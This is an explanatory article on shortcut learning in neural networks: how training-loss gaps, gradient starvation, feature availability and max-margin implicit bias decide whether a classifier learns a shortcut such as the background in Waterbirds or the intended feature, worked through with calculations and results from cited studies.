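# When small training loss gaps decide which solution a neural network learns

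## Two solutions and the loss gap between them

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to fit its training data with an easier rule than the one its designers intended. The easier rule, called the shortcut, fails when conditions change. The designers' rule is called the intended solution. In many training sets, the shortcut makes a few mistakes that the intended solution avoids, so the intended solution has a slightly lower training loss. Researchers do not yet know how large and how steady this loss gap must be for training to reliably produce the intended solution. They have only partial measurements, mostly from small networks.

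Our running example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Its dataset, Waterbirds, was built by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who placed photographed birds on scenes of land or water. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, break down the 4,795 training images as follows: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can classify these images by the bird or by the background, and using the background gives the right answer on 95% of them. The two rules give different answers only on the 240 mismatched images, so these are the distinguishing examples.

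The background is also easier to classify than the bird. In an experiment in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023), one classifier learned to identify the bird type and another learned to identify the background. Both reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but on new images the bird classifier reached 88% and the background classifier 96%.

The framing goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues grouped a range of failures under the name "shortcut learning". Their examples included classifiers that recognized cows on grass but missed them elsewhere, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray. They sorted decision rules into nested sets: all possible rules, those that fit the training data, those that also work on new data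 from the same source, and the intended solution, which still works when the source changes. Shortcuts work on new data from the same source but fail when the source changes. In a toy demonstration, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners, and a small network learned the corners and ignored the shapes. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over position, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that people decide which rule is the intended one.

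They traced the outcome to four factors (architecture, training data, loss function and optimization) and concluded that networks always learn the easiest solution. "Always" now looks too strong, because Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found small networks that pick up a shortcut and later reorganize around the true rule. The conclusion also needed a definition of "easiest" that did not simply mean "whatever the network learned".

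### Loss, gradients and circuits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss on one image measures how bad the network's answer is. Here it is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 nats at p = 0.99, 0.69 nats at p = 0.5, and 4.6 nats at p = 0.01, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Training loss is the average loss over the training data.

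Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. At each step the computer finds the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss at the old weights

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole training set, so in practice each step uses a small random sample called a batch. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* treats the gradient from a sample as the true gradient plus noise that averages to zero. The variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size.

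A circuit is the part of a network's weights that carries out one computation, such as detecting water behind the bird. A network can contain both a background circuit and a bird circuit and add their outputs. So a network often learns both solutions to some degree, and experimenters test how much it relies on each by using images where the background doesn't match the bird.

### The size and sign of the gap

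The loss gap is the training loss of the shortcut minus the training loss of the intended solution. A positive gap favours the intended solution.

Suppose the background matches the bird on 99 images out of 100, and suppose the bird rule is perfect. Someone who sees only the background cannot know which images are the exceptions. The best available policy is to put 99% probability on the label that the background suggests. That is calibrated confidence: answers given at 99% turn out right 99% of the time. The background rule's loss is then

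0.99 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.01 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats per example.

The perfect rule has a loss of 0 at full confidence. A real network can only approach this, because complete certainty would require infinitely large output scores. The gap between the two rules is 0.056 nats, and more than four fifths of it comes from the 1% of images that the background rule gets wrong. This is the smallest gap possible for the background rule on these data. Its loss rises to 0.070 nats at 99.9% confidence and to 0.127 nats at 90%. In Waterbirds itself, exceptions are more common over water than over land, and a background rule that accounts for this has a loss of about 0.17 nats.

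These gaps are averages, and the total gap is the average times the number of examples. In the 99% case, the total is 5.6 nats for 100 images and 56,000 for a million. The average can also fall while the total rises. If the training set has exactly one exception, going from 100 images to a million lowers the average gap from 0.056 nats to about 0.000015 but raises the total from 5.6 to about 15. An ordinary gradient step depends on the average, so one exception in a million barely moves the weights. Theories that treat learning as weighing evidence between rules use the total, so under them the larger training set provides slightly stronger evidence for the bird.

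The gap can be positive, negative or zero. Waterbirds as Sagawa and colleagues built it has a positive gap, since the intended solution gets the 240 exceptions right. Without those images, both rules fit every training image and the gap is zero. Researchers use both versions, which *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, lists as Waterbirds 95% and Waterbirds 100%. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same kind of pretrained image network with and without the exceptions and measured accuracy on the worst of the four groups. It averaged 74.9% over five runs with the 240 images and 33.4% without them, so including these images, a twentieth of the data, raised it by about 40 percentage points. Even then, accuracy on the worst group was well below the 93.6% accuracy over all test images. At zero gap, the network still did not rely wholly on the background, perhaps because its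 earlier training had already equipped it to recognize animals.

The gap is negative when errors in the training labels give the intended solution a higher loss than the alternative. For example, an annotator might glance at the water and write "waterbird" for a land bird. If 1% of the labels contradict the bird and none contradict the background, the calibrated bird rule has a loss of 0.056 nats, the background rule has zero loss, and the gap is −0.056. Better optimization doesn't help here, because the wrong rule has the lower training loss.

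### Why a lower final loss is not sufficient

Each update depends on the gradient at the current weights, not on the loss that a complete bird detector would have. Early in training, the network may have no usable bird circuit. A small change that makes the output depend slightly on how blue the picture is immediately lowers the loss on most images. A small change towards a bird detector may do very little, because several layers have to work together before the shape of a beak is useful. So the weights move towards relying on the background, even though the bird rule would eventually reach a lower loss.

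*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares training to mechanics, with the gradient acting as a force on a moving object. A ball released on a hillside rolls down the slope beneath it, even if there is a deeper valley over the ridge. This comparison is a bit too pessimistic, because a network with very many weights may well have a downhill route from the shortcut to the intended solution. But once the shortcut handles most examples, those examples contribute little gradient, and whether training finds the route depends on the slope that remains.

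*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that a network can favor the less predictive of two features. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The synthetic data had a core feature that predicted the label correctly on 90% of examples and a shortcut feature that did so on 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times stronger in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and further layers increased it.

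The same team then trained image networks on Waterbirds, with the bird predicting the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much more steeply than it would for the optimal classifier. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) measured availability for real images. In Waterbirds, the labelling that the network had in effect learned was less predictive than the true labels but more available.

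The original Waterbirds results contain a further complication. After ordinary training to convergence, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified 100% of every training group correctly, the 56 waterbirds on land included. Its training loss was close to zero, just as the intended solution's would be. Yet on test images its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, against 97.3% on average. One would expect figures like these from a network that reads the background and memorizes many of the exceptions. A positive gap counts against a plain background rule, and it has no force against a background rule with a stored list of exceptions. (Networks do sometimes replace memorized answers with a general rule long after they have fitted the data, which researchers call grokking.)

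### Four senses of a consistent advantage

An advantage can be consistent across examples, across batches, over the course of training or across repeated runs, and it may be consistent in one of these senses but not in the others.

The average gap of 0.056 nats is spread very unevenly across examples. The perfect bird rule is ahead by 0.01 nats on each of the 99 ordinary images and by 4.6 on the exception. A gap of 0.056 on every image would have the same average but produce quite different gradients. Chou and Hoang measured how sharply examples can conflict. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest integer instead. When the conflict was strongest, the gradient from examples the shortcut got right pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction to the gradient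 from examples it got wrong. An average loss hides such differences between examples, so the method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tracks the loss of each example separately.

How consistent the gradient is across batches depends on how often the distinguishing examples appear. If they make up 1% of the data, 72% of batches of 32 contain none, compared with about 8% of batches of 256. In a batch without any, the gradient pushes a network that relies on the background to become more confident in it. When a distinguishing example does appear, it pushes hard the other way. At 99% confidence, the two pushes cancel on average, but not in any single step.

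The advantage can also change during training. Colored-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label. In the experiments of *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks learn the colour quickly at first, and the digit becomes dominant only later. Noise in the data can keep the colour dominant. The order in which networks learn the two rules cannot be inferred from the loss gap between the finished rules.

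A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that even broad findings about a model can change with the seed, and that averaging over seeds assumes in advance that the differences between runs are noise. Those differences are much of what one wants to know when studying which of two solutions a network learns. Saying that a network "reliably" learns one of them therefore has to mean that it does so in nearly all runs.

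Chou and Hoang used 30 seeds for each of the four combinations of network and training data in the table below. They counted a run as a success if, at any check, it got all 2,048 examples right in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. The shortcut's best possible loss was 0.69 nats when it was right on half the training examples, and so carried no information, and 0.33 nats when it was right on 90%. The true rule has a loss of 0 in both cases, so these figures are also the loss gaps.

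| Network | Gap 0.69 nats (shortcut right on 50%) | Gap 0.33 nats (shortcut right on 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 of 30 seeds | 0 of 30 seeds |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 of 30 seeds | 23 of 30 seeds |

In the one-layer network, a larger gap went with more successes, but in the two-layer network, halving the gap raised the success rate from 0% to 77%. These are tiny models on an artificial task, and Chou and Hoang describe their account of the cause as correlational. Still, the table rules out any single threshold in nats that applies to all networks regardless of their architecture and how the shortcut behaves in training.

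## When the shortcut is learned first

A network learns some rules sooner than others, and the rules it learns early change the training signal for later ones. This is one reason the loss gap between two fully learned rules is a poor predictor of which one training produces.

### Why some features are faster

Differences in speed already appear in a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but its layers still have to learn together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how training proceeds in this case, using squared error as the loss. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, or modes. Each mode has a strength s, which measures how strongly a pattern in the input goes with a pattern in the output. With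 two layers of weights, the network's response to a mode is a product u of one weight from each layer. If both weights start equal and small, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor u appears because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so while both are near zero neither moves much. The response stays flat for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. The time it takes to grow from u₀ to u is

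t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

Apart from the logarithmic factor, this time is inversely proportional to the strength. If the background had strength 4 and the bird strength 1, and both responses started at 0.001, the network would half-learn the background at 1.04τ and the bird at 3.45τ.

The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged starting weights. Simulations from small random weights came close to it, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the task. In their solution the modes don't interact, so learning the background doesn't slow down learning the bird. The loss has no false minima, and a network with enough hidden units eventually learns every mode, including the one for the bird.

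"Strength" here mixes two properties that Hermann and colleagues separate, predictivity and availability. Their theory covers very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In this theory, a network's reliance on a feature grows with the product of the feature's availability and a measure of its predictivity. That measure is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network relies more on the less reliable feature once it is about 1.24 times as available. The formula rests on several approximations, so I would not read the second decimal as a prediction about real networks.

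Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, reached a similar condition for which feature comes first. If α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right, a network starts with the shortcut when

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > intended strength.

In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the background needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. The paper also describes an image network that was trained on Waterbirds and shown birds and backgrounds separately. Its output scores for the background levelled off much sooner than its scores for the bird.

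Changing a feature's availability while holding its predictivity fixed is the better way to test whether availability matters. Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. An image network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. In Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on images where the bird and background didn't match.

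### How a learned shortcut weakens the signal

With cross-entropy, features interact, unlike in the linear solution. Once the network can label an image correctly with high confidence from the background alone, that image contributes almost no gradient, a state called saturation. A bird detector would have helped with the same image, but little error remains for it to correct. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

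A model with two weights is enough to calculate the size of the effect. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended feature always equals y, and the shortcut feature equals y on a fraction 1 − e of the examples and −y on the rest. The model adds a times the shortcut feature to b times the intended feature, and passes the total through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) to get a probability. Its average loss is

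L = (1 − e) ln(1 + exp(−(b + a))) + e ln(1 + exp(−(b − a))).

The pull toward the intended feature is the rate at which the loss falls as b rises:

−∂L/∂b = (1 − e) σ(−(b + a)) + e σ(a − b).

Each σ in this expression is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, so the pull is that probability averaged over the training set. At the start both weights are zero, so every answer has probability one half and the pull is 0.5.

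Now suppose the model learns the shortcut while b is still near zero. The weight a settles where the shortcut is calibrated, at ln((1 − e)/e). The model then gives the wrong answer probability e on ordinary examples and 1 − e on exceptions, and the pull becomes

(1 − e) × e + e × (1 − e) = 2e(1 − e).

For e = 1%, this is 0.0198, about 25 times weaker than at the start. Half of it comes from the exceptions and half from the small remaining uncertainty in the predictions for the other 99% of examples.

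| Exceptions to the shortcut | Loss gap | Pull once the shortcut is calibrated | Weaker than at the start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 nats | 0.18 | 2.8 times |
| 1% | 0.056 nats | 0.0198 | 25 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 nats | 0.0020 | 250 times |

The network learns the shortcut first only if the shortcut is more available than the intended feature. At the start, the pull toward the shortcut is 0.5 − e, or 0.49 in the 1% case, slightly less than the pull toward the intended feature. The ratio of the two pulls is 1 − 2e, which is the factor 2α − 1 in Fazla and Hashemi's condition. If the two signals in the input were equal, the network would learn the intended feature at least as fast from the first step, and the starvation would never begin.

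### A delay, and what a finite run makes of it

In this model, starvation delays learning of the intended feature but cannot prevent it. The probability of a wrong answer is above zero for any finite weights, so raising b always lowers the loss, if only slightly. The loss is also convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. With enough steps, b overtakes a and the model gets the exceptions right as well. The shortcut then partly recedes, with its weight falling from 4.6 toward 2.3 for e = 1% while b keeps growing.

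At a learning rate of 0.01, with a shortcut fast enough to stay calibrated as b grows, b takes roughly 16,500 steps to reach about 2.6, where the network starts getting the exceptions right. Without the shortcut, it would take about 1,600 steps. The delay is about tenfold rather than 25-fold because the pull would have weakened even without the shortcut as the model grew confident. A run that ended at 10,000 steps would get every exception wrong, and someone looking only at the result could easily conclude that the network was unable to learn the bird.

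Low availability makes the delay much longer. If the bird's signal in the input is a tenth as strong, each step moves its weight a tenth as far, and each unit of weight moves the score a tenth as much, so learning takes 100 times as long, or about 1.65 million steps. Layers also add to the delay. In a two-layer linear network under the same loss, u grows at a rate proportional to both the pull and u itself. Growing from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 4.6 units of time at a pull of 0.5 and about 116 at a pull of 0.0198, so the time increases by the full factor of 25 between the two pulls. Most training schedules also shrink the learning rate toward zero, which limits how far the weights can move however many steps remain.

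Learning the shortcut first only delays the other solution in the two-weight model, but in real networks, memorization or weight decay can prevent it from being learned at all. If a large network memorizes the exceptions individually, they stop contributing gradient, and the shortcut can become more confident on all the other examples. Together, these changes remove both halves of the remaining pull toward the other solution. Weight decay can also outweigh a pull as small as 0.02.

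### Networks that stay on the shortcut

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the effect. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a linearized network with weight decay when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples they help to classify. The theorem is consistent with the calculation above because weight decay sets a finite end point at which the weaker feature can remain underused.

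They also tested the mechanism by blocking saturation. Their method, spectral decoupling, penalizes large output scores instead of large weights, so that no example becomes fully saturated. In one task, the network had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Gender served as the shortcut, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group. A version of the penalty with four tuned settings raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by three points. Because the images and labels stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that saturation was limiting how well the network learned the hair feature.

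Their coloured-digit experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy on test images with reversed colours was 23.7% after ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. But a quarter of the training labels did not match the digit, and only about 15% did not match the colour. The loss gap was therefore negative, about −0.14 nats, so a network could get a lower training loss by following the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on the test condition, and they recommended reading the result only as a probe of which features a network can be made to learn.

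The best-known demonstration at zero gap comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half determined the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their answers, although one of the same networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

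In a second experiment, the harder features were more accurate than the simple one. One of 50 input coordinates was a simple feature that a single threshold could classify with 95% accuracy. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternated across seven bands, and any one of these coordinates determined the label perfectly. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% test accuracy. With it, networks of all six sizes scored 94–95% on test data, and fell to chance when Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple coordinate. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay found no setting that helped.

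The simple coordinate was uninformative on 10% of examples and perfect on the rest, so its best loss was 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069 nats. This loss gap is slightly larger than the one in the 99% bird example, but it was not enough to make the networks learn the banded features. The training accuracies suggest a reason. They ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, well above the 95% that the simple feature could provide, so the networks must have memorized most of the examples it got wrong. That removed most of the loss gap that favoured the banded features.

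Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network learns the simple feature and leaves the complex one almost untouched. Their proof covers only a small, fixed number of training steps and uses the hinge loss. This loss is exactly zero once an example is classified correctly by a set margin, so saturation is complete and starvation can be permanent. Cross-entropy always leaves some gradient, but that may make no practical difference on data like these. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also used stacked digits and photographs, and accuracy outside the training distribution did not rise late in training. The suggested reason is that the network had lost the random initial features it might have used to build a photograph detector.

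*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) returned to the digit-and-photograph task with a four-layer network. After ordinary training, swapping the digit changed nearly every answer, while swapping the photograph changed none. Yunis then identified the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix and retrained from fresh weights, keeping the new network from using those directions. Repeating this many times removed more and more of the digit signal. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but in the later rounds swapping the photograph produced error rates above 60%.

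So the network could already fit the data through the photographs, but the digits had kept it from doing so. Blocking the old solution had no such effect when the solution was treated as one long list of numbers rather than as matrices. Muon, an optimizer that gives weaker directions relatively larger updates, also had no such effect. On larger image networks, the blocking method gained almost nothing over training several networks from different random starts. Yunis suspects that those networks rediscovered the same features in a rearranged form.

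### When a stronger shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang found that a more reliable shortcut made the intended rule easier to learn in some networks, the reverse of what the results so far suggest. In their odd-or-even task, the five integers ranged from 0 to 19, and the shortcut depends only on the largest. Each run used 16,384 training examples and lasted 15,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with a check every 100 epochs. The table adds an intermediate setting and two more networks to the results given earlier, and counts successful runs out of 30.

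| Network | Shortcut right on 50% | Right on 70% | Right on 90% | Gradient ratio at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8.8 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10.6 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 | 26.7 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 | 16.8 |

As the shortcut became more reliable, success became more common with two layers, reaching 77% of runs with two heads, but rarer with one layer. The successful two-layer runs at 90% reliability learned the shortcut first. They were soon almost perfect on examples where it worked and almost always wrong on the others. They recovered between a few hundred and more than 10,000 epochs later, so a shorter experiment would have counted many of them as failures.

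The gradient ratio in the last column is measured at the end of training and compares the gradient from examples that contradict the shortcut with the gradient from examples that agree with it. Chou and Hoang's explanation starts from saturation, meaning that once the shortcut fits the majority of examples, those examples contribute little gradient and most of it comes from the exceptions. A two-layer network has enough capacity to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut, whereas in a one-layer network the two compete for the same weights.

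In the two-weight model, when a calibrated shortcut is right on 90% of examples, each exception pushes nine times as hard as an ordinary example, but there are nine times fewer exceptions, so the two groups balance at a ratio of nine. The one-layer, one-head network ended very close to this point, with a ratio of 8.8 and the two gradients pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. It seems to have been stuck, not just slow, because there was hardly any net push. In the two-layer networks the average ratio was 26.7, but a few extreme runs inflated it, and the median was 12.1. Chou and Hoang attribute the excess over nine to the reorganization itself, so it may be a result of the switch to the true rule and not its cause.

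Saturation alone can't explain why a shortcut that is right on 90% of examples worked better than a useless one that is right on 50%. Each exception pulls harder toward the true rule when exceptions are rare, but the total pull is smaller. By the formula above, it is 0.18 at 90% and 0.5 at 50%. The shortcut may also teach the network something the true rule needs. To answer for the largest integer, the network has to represent whether a single integer is odd or even, and the sum requires the same information about all five.

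Chou and Hoang's measurements are at least compatible with this. They tracked how closely the output of the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to read) followed the odd-even distinction. On a scale with a maximum of 0.87, two-layer, two-head networks trained at 90% scored 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest, before most had learned the sum. Networks trained at 50% scored 0.29. In a version with remainders after division by three, where the first integer was the shortcut, the same network succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time and in 93% when it was right only 15% of the time. It never succeeded when the shortcut was right a third of the time, the chance level. A shortcut that is right less often than chance still carries information about the label, so this result is compatible with both accounts.

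Some runs learned the true rule and then lost it. With weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% still got a perfect score at some check, but 15 of them later fell back to nearly complete reliance on the shortcut, and the other six settled on the true rule. Some runs also regressed at a weight decay of 0.1, so the 77% is the share of runs that ever found the rule, and the share that would have kept it is lower.

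The evidence for the mechanism remains correlational, since Chou and Hoang leave direct interventions to future work. The claim that depth helps has the weakest support. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by three and the shortcut used the largest integer, a one-layer network succeeded in half its runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%. When Chou and Hoang limited the integers to the range 0 to 10, which makes the sum easier to learn, and kept weight decay at 0.1, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs whether the shortcut was right on 50%, 70% or 90% of examples.

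## When both solutions fit every training example

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, accuracy no longer distinguishes a bird detector from a background detector with a stored list of exceptions, but cross-entropy loss still does. If the correct answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by a margin m, the loss on that example is ln(1 + exp(−m)), or roughly exp(−m) when m is large. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights long after the network stops making errors on the training images.

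Scaling up the weights of any solution that fits the data lowers its loss, so a fair comparison holds the size of the weights fixed. Size is usually measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a linear classifier, the normalized margin γ is the smallest margin in the training set divided by the norm. At norm R, the worst example has a loss of about exp(−γR). If two solutions have γ = 1 and γ = 1.4, and each has the same margin on every example, their losses at a norm of 10 are about 0.000045 and 0.0000008 nats. The first loss is more than 50 times the second, although the difference between them is tiny.

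### The pull toward large margins

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent favours the larger normalized margin. Their theorem covers linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier can fit perfectly. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the smallest-norm weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This is the max-margin solution. The loss contains no term that rewards a small norm, so the preference is a case of implicit regularization. It arises because the examples with the smallest margins are the last to saturate, so they eventually supply nearly all of the gradient.

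The classifier's direction approaches the max-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance between the two directions falls only as 1/ln t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops a thousandfold while the distance only halves, and the next halving would take until step 10¹². Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Nearly all of the improvement in validation error came by epoch 400.

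Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Many ReLU networks have this property once their bias terms are removed. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect accuracy, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. But the limiting direction of the weights need only satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, and its margin can be far from the largest possible.

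In their experiments on handwritten digits, the normalized margin had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than standard computer arithmetic can represent. For linear classifiers, *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a proof that aggressive step sizes improve the rate to 1/t. Ordinary training doesn't use such steps, so a real run usually stops well short of the max-margin solution, and the features it learned first still influence the result.

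### The price of a memorized exception

A small linear example shows how the max-margin preference can favour a shortcut. Suppose the intended feature has size 1 and is always right. A weight of 1 on it gives every example a margin of 1, with a squared norm of 1. The shortcut has size 3, so a weight of 1/3 gives the ordinary examples the same margin, with a squared norm of only 1/9.

On each of k exceptions the shortcut gives a score of −1, and the classifier has to add 2 from somewhere else. Suppose every image also contains a private noise direction of size 10, a pattern of pixels that no other image shares. A weight of 0.2 on that direction supplies the missing 2 and changes no other answer. It adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared norm, so the shortcut with its memorized exceptions costs

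1/9 + 0.04k.

This is below 1 for every k up to 22, and the formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With 22 exceptions, a plain shortcut without memorization has a training loss 0.106 nats higher than the intended solution if there are 1,000 images, and 0.00026 nats higher if there are a million. For both dataset sizes, the memorizing version of the shortcut is slightly favored over the intended solution at 22 exceptions and slightly disfavored at 23.

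The true optimum mixes the two solutions, because the squared norm is lower when two features share the score than when one supplies all of it. Let c = 1/9 + 0.04k. If the two features together must give ordinary examples a margin of 1, the lowest squared norm is c/(1 + c), and the shortcut supplies a share 1/(1 + c) of the score. At k = 22 the mixture has a squared norm of 0.50, about half that of either solution alone.

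| Exceptions in training | Squared norm, shortcut alone | Shortcut's share of the score in the best mixture | Score on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 87% | −0.74 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 66% | −0.32 |
| 22 | 0.99 | 50.2% | −0.004 |
| 23 | 1.03 | 49.2% | +0.015 |
| 100 | 4.11 | 20% | +0.61 |

The last column gives the score on an exception that wasn't in the training set, for which the classifier has no memorized correction. A negative score is a wrong answer. So the mixture changes sides at the same point as the comparison between the pure solutions, although the change in the weights is gradual. Close to the threshold, a little noise in either feature would decide individual test images. (Ordinary examples have private directions too, and using them shifts the threshold slightly, to 21.6 exceptions when there are 1,000 ordinary examples.)

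The threshold of 22 depends entirely on the chosen sizes. Private directions of size 20 would reduce the penalty for each exception to 0.01 and raise the threshold to 88. High-dimensional inputs such as photographs contain a lot of private detail, so the penalty for memorizing them is small.

### Larger networks and noisy features

More capacity gives a network more ways to memorize. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens as models grow past the size needed to fit the training data. They gave rare groups extra weight in the loss so that each group counted equally. On the celebrity photographs, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Wide networks had no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they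 trained a linear classifier on random features of the images. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 features, and was at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. On both datasets, the larger models had better average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples. When they replaced the shortcut with noise, larger models did better on the worst group too, which links the harm to the shortcut. Larger models did worse only when exceptions to the shortcut were rare enough and the shortcut was a clean enough signal relative to the intended feature.

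Their theory compares squared norms as in the linear example, but the intended feature is now noisy. A classifier that relies on it must memorize a constant fraction of the training set, so its squared norm grows in proportion to the number of examples. The shortcut's squared norm grows only with the number of exceptions. The number of exceptions needed is therefore a proportion of the training set. For example, 1,000 exceptions may be too few in a dataset of ten million images, even though a perfect intended feature would need only 22 at that size or at ten thousand.

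*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a similar condition that doesn't refer to particular features. It uses the ratio of the norm needed to separate the exceptions alone to the norm needed to separate all the data. The max-margin classifier must put substantial weight on the shortcut when this ratio is close to zero, and can put only a small weight on it when the ratio is close to one.

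This also explains why giving exceptions extra weight in the loss had so little effect on the large models. Extra weight changes how much an example contributes to the loss, but the max-margin solution depends only on which examples must be classified correctly. Removing ordinary examples does change that solution. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, and a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. In the linear example, too, a shortcut that is right on exactly half the examples does not help increase the margin.

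### A shortcut preferred to a perfect feature

A model can come to rely on the shortcut even when the intended feature has no noise. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each. One coordinate always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

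After 50,000 epochs, the classifier had perfect training accuracy and a training loss of about 10⁻⁹, but it got fewer than 40% of the test examples right. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut worked and about 30% of the exceptions. The classifier had used the noise coordinates to memorize the training exceptions. It had fewer weights than training examples, so this kind of failure doesn't require an oversized model.

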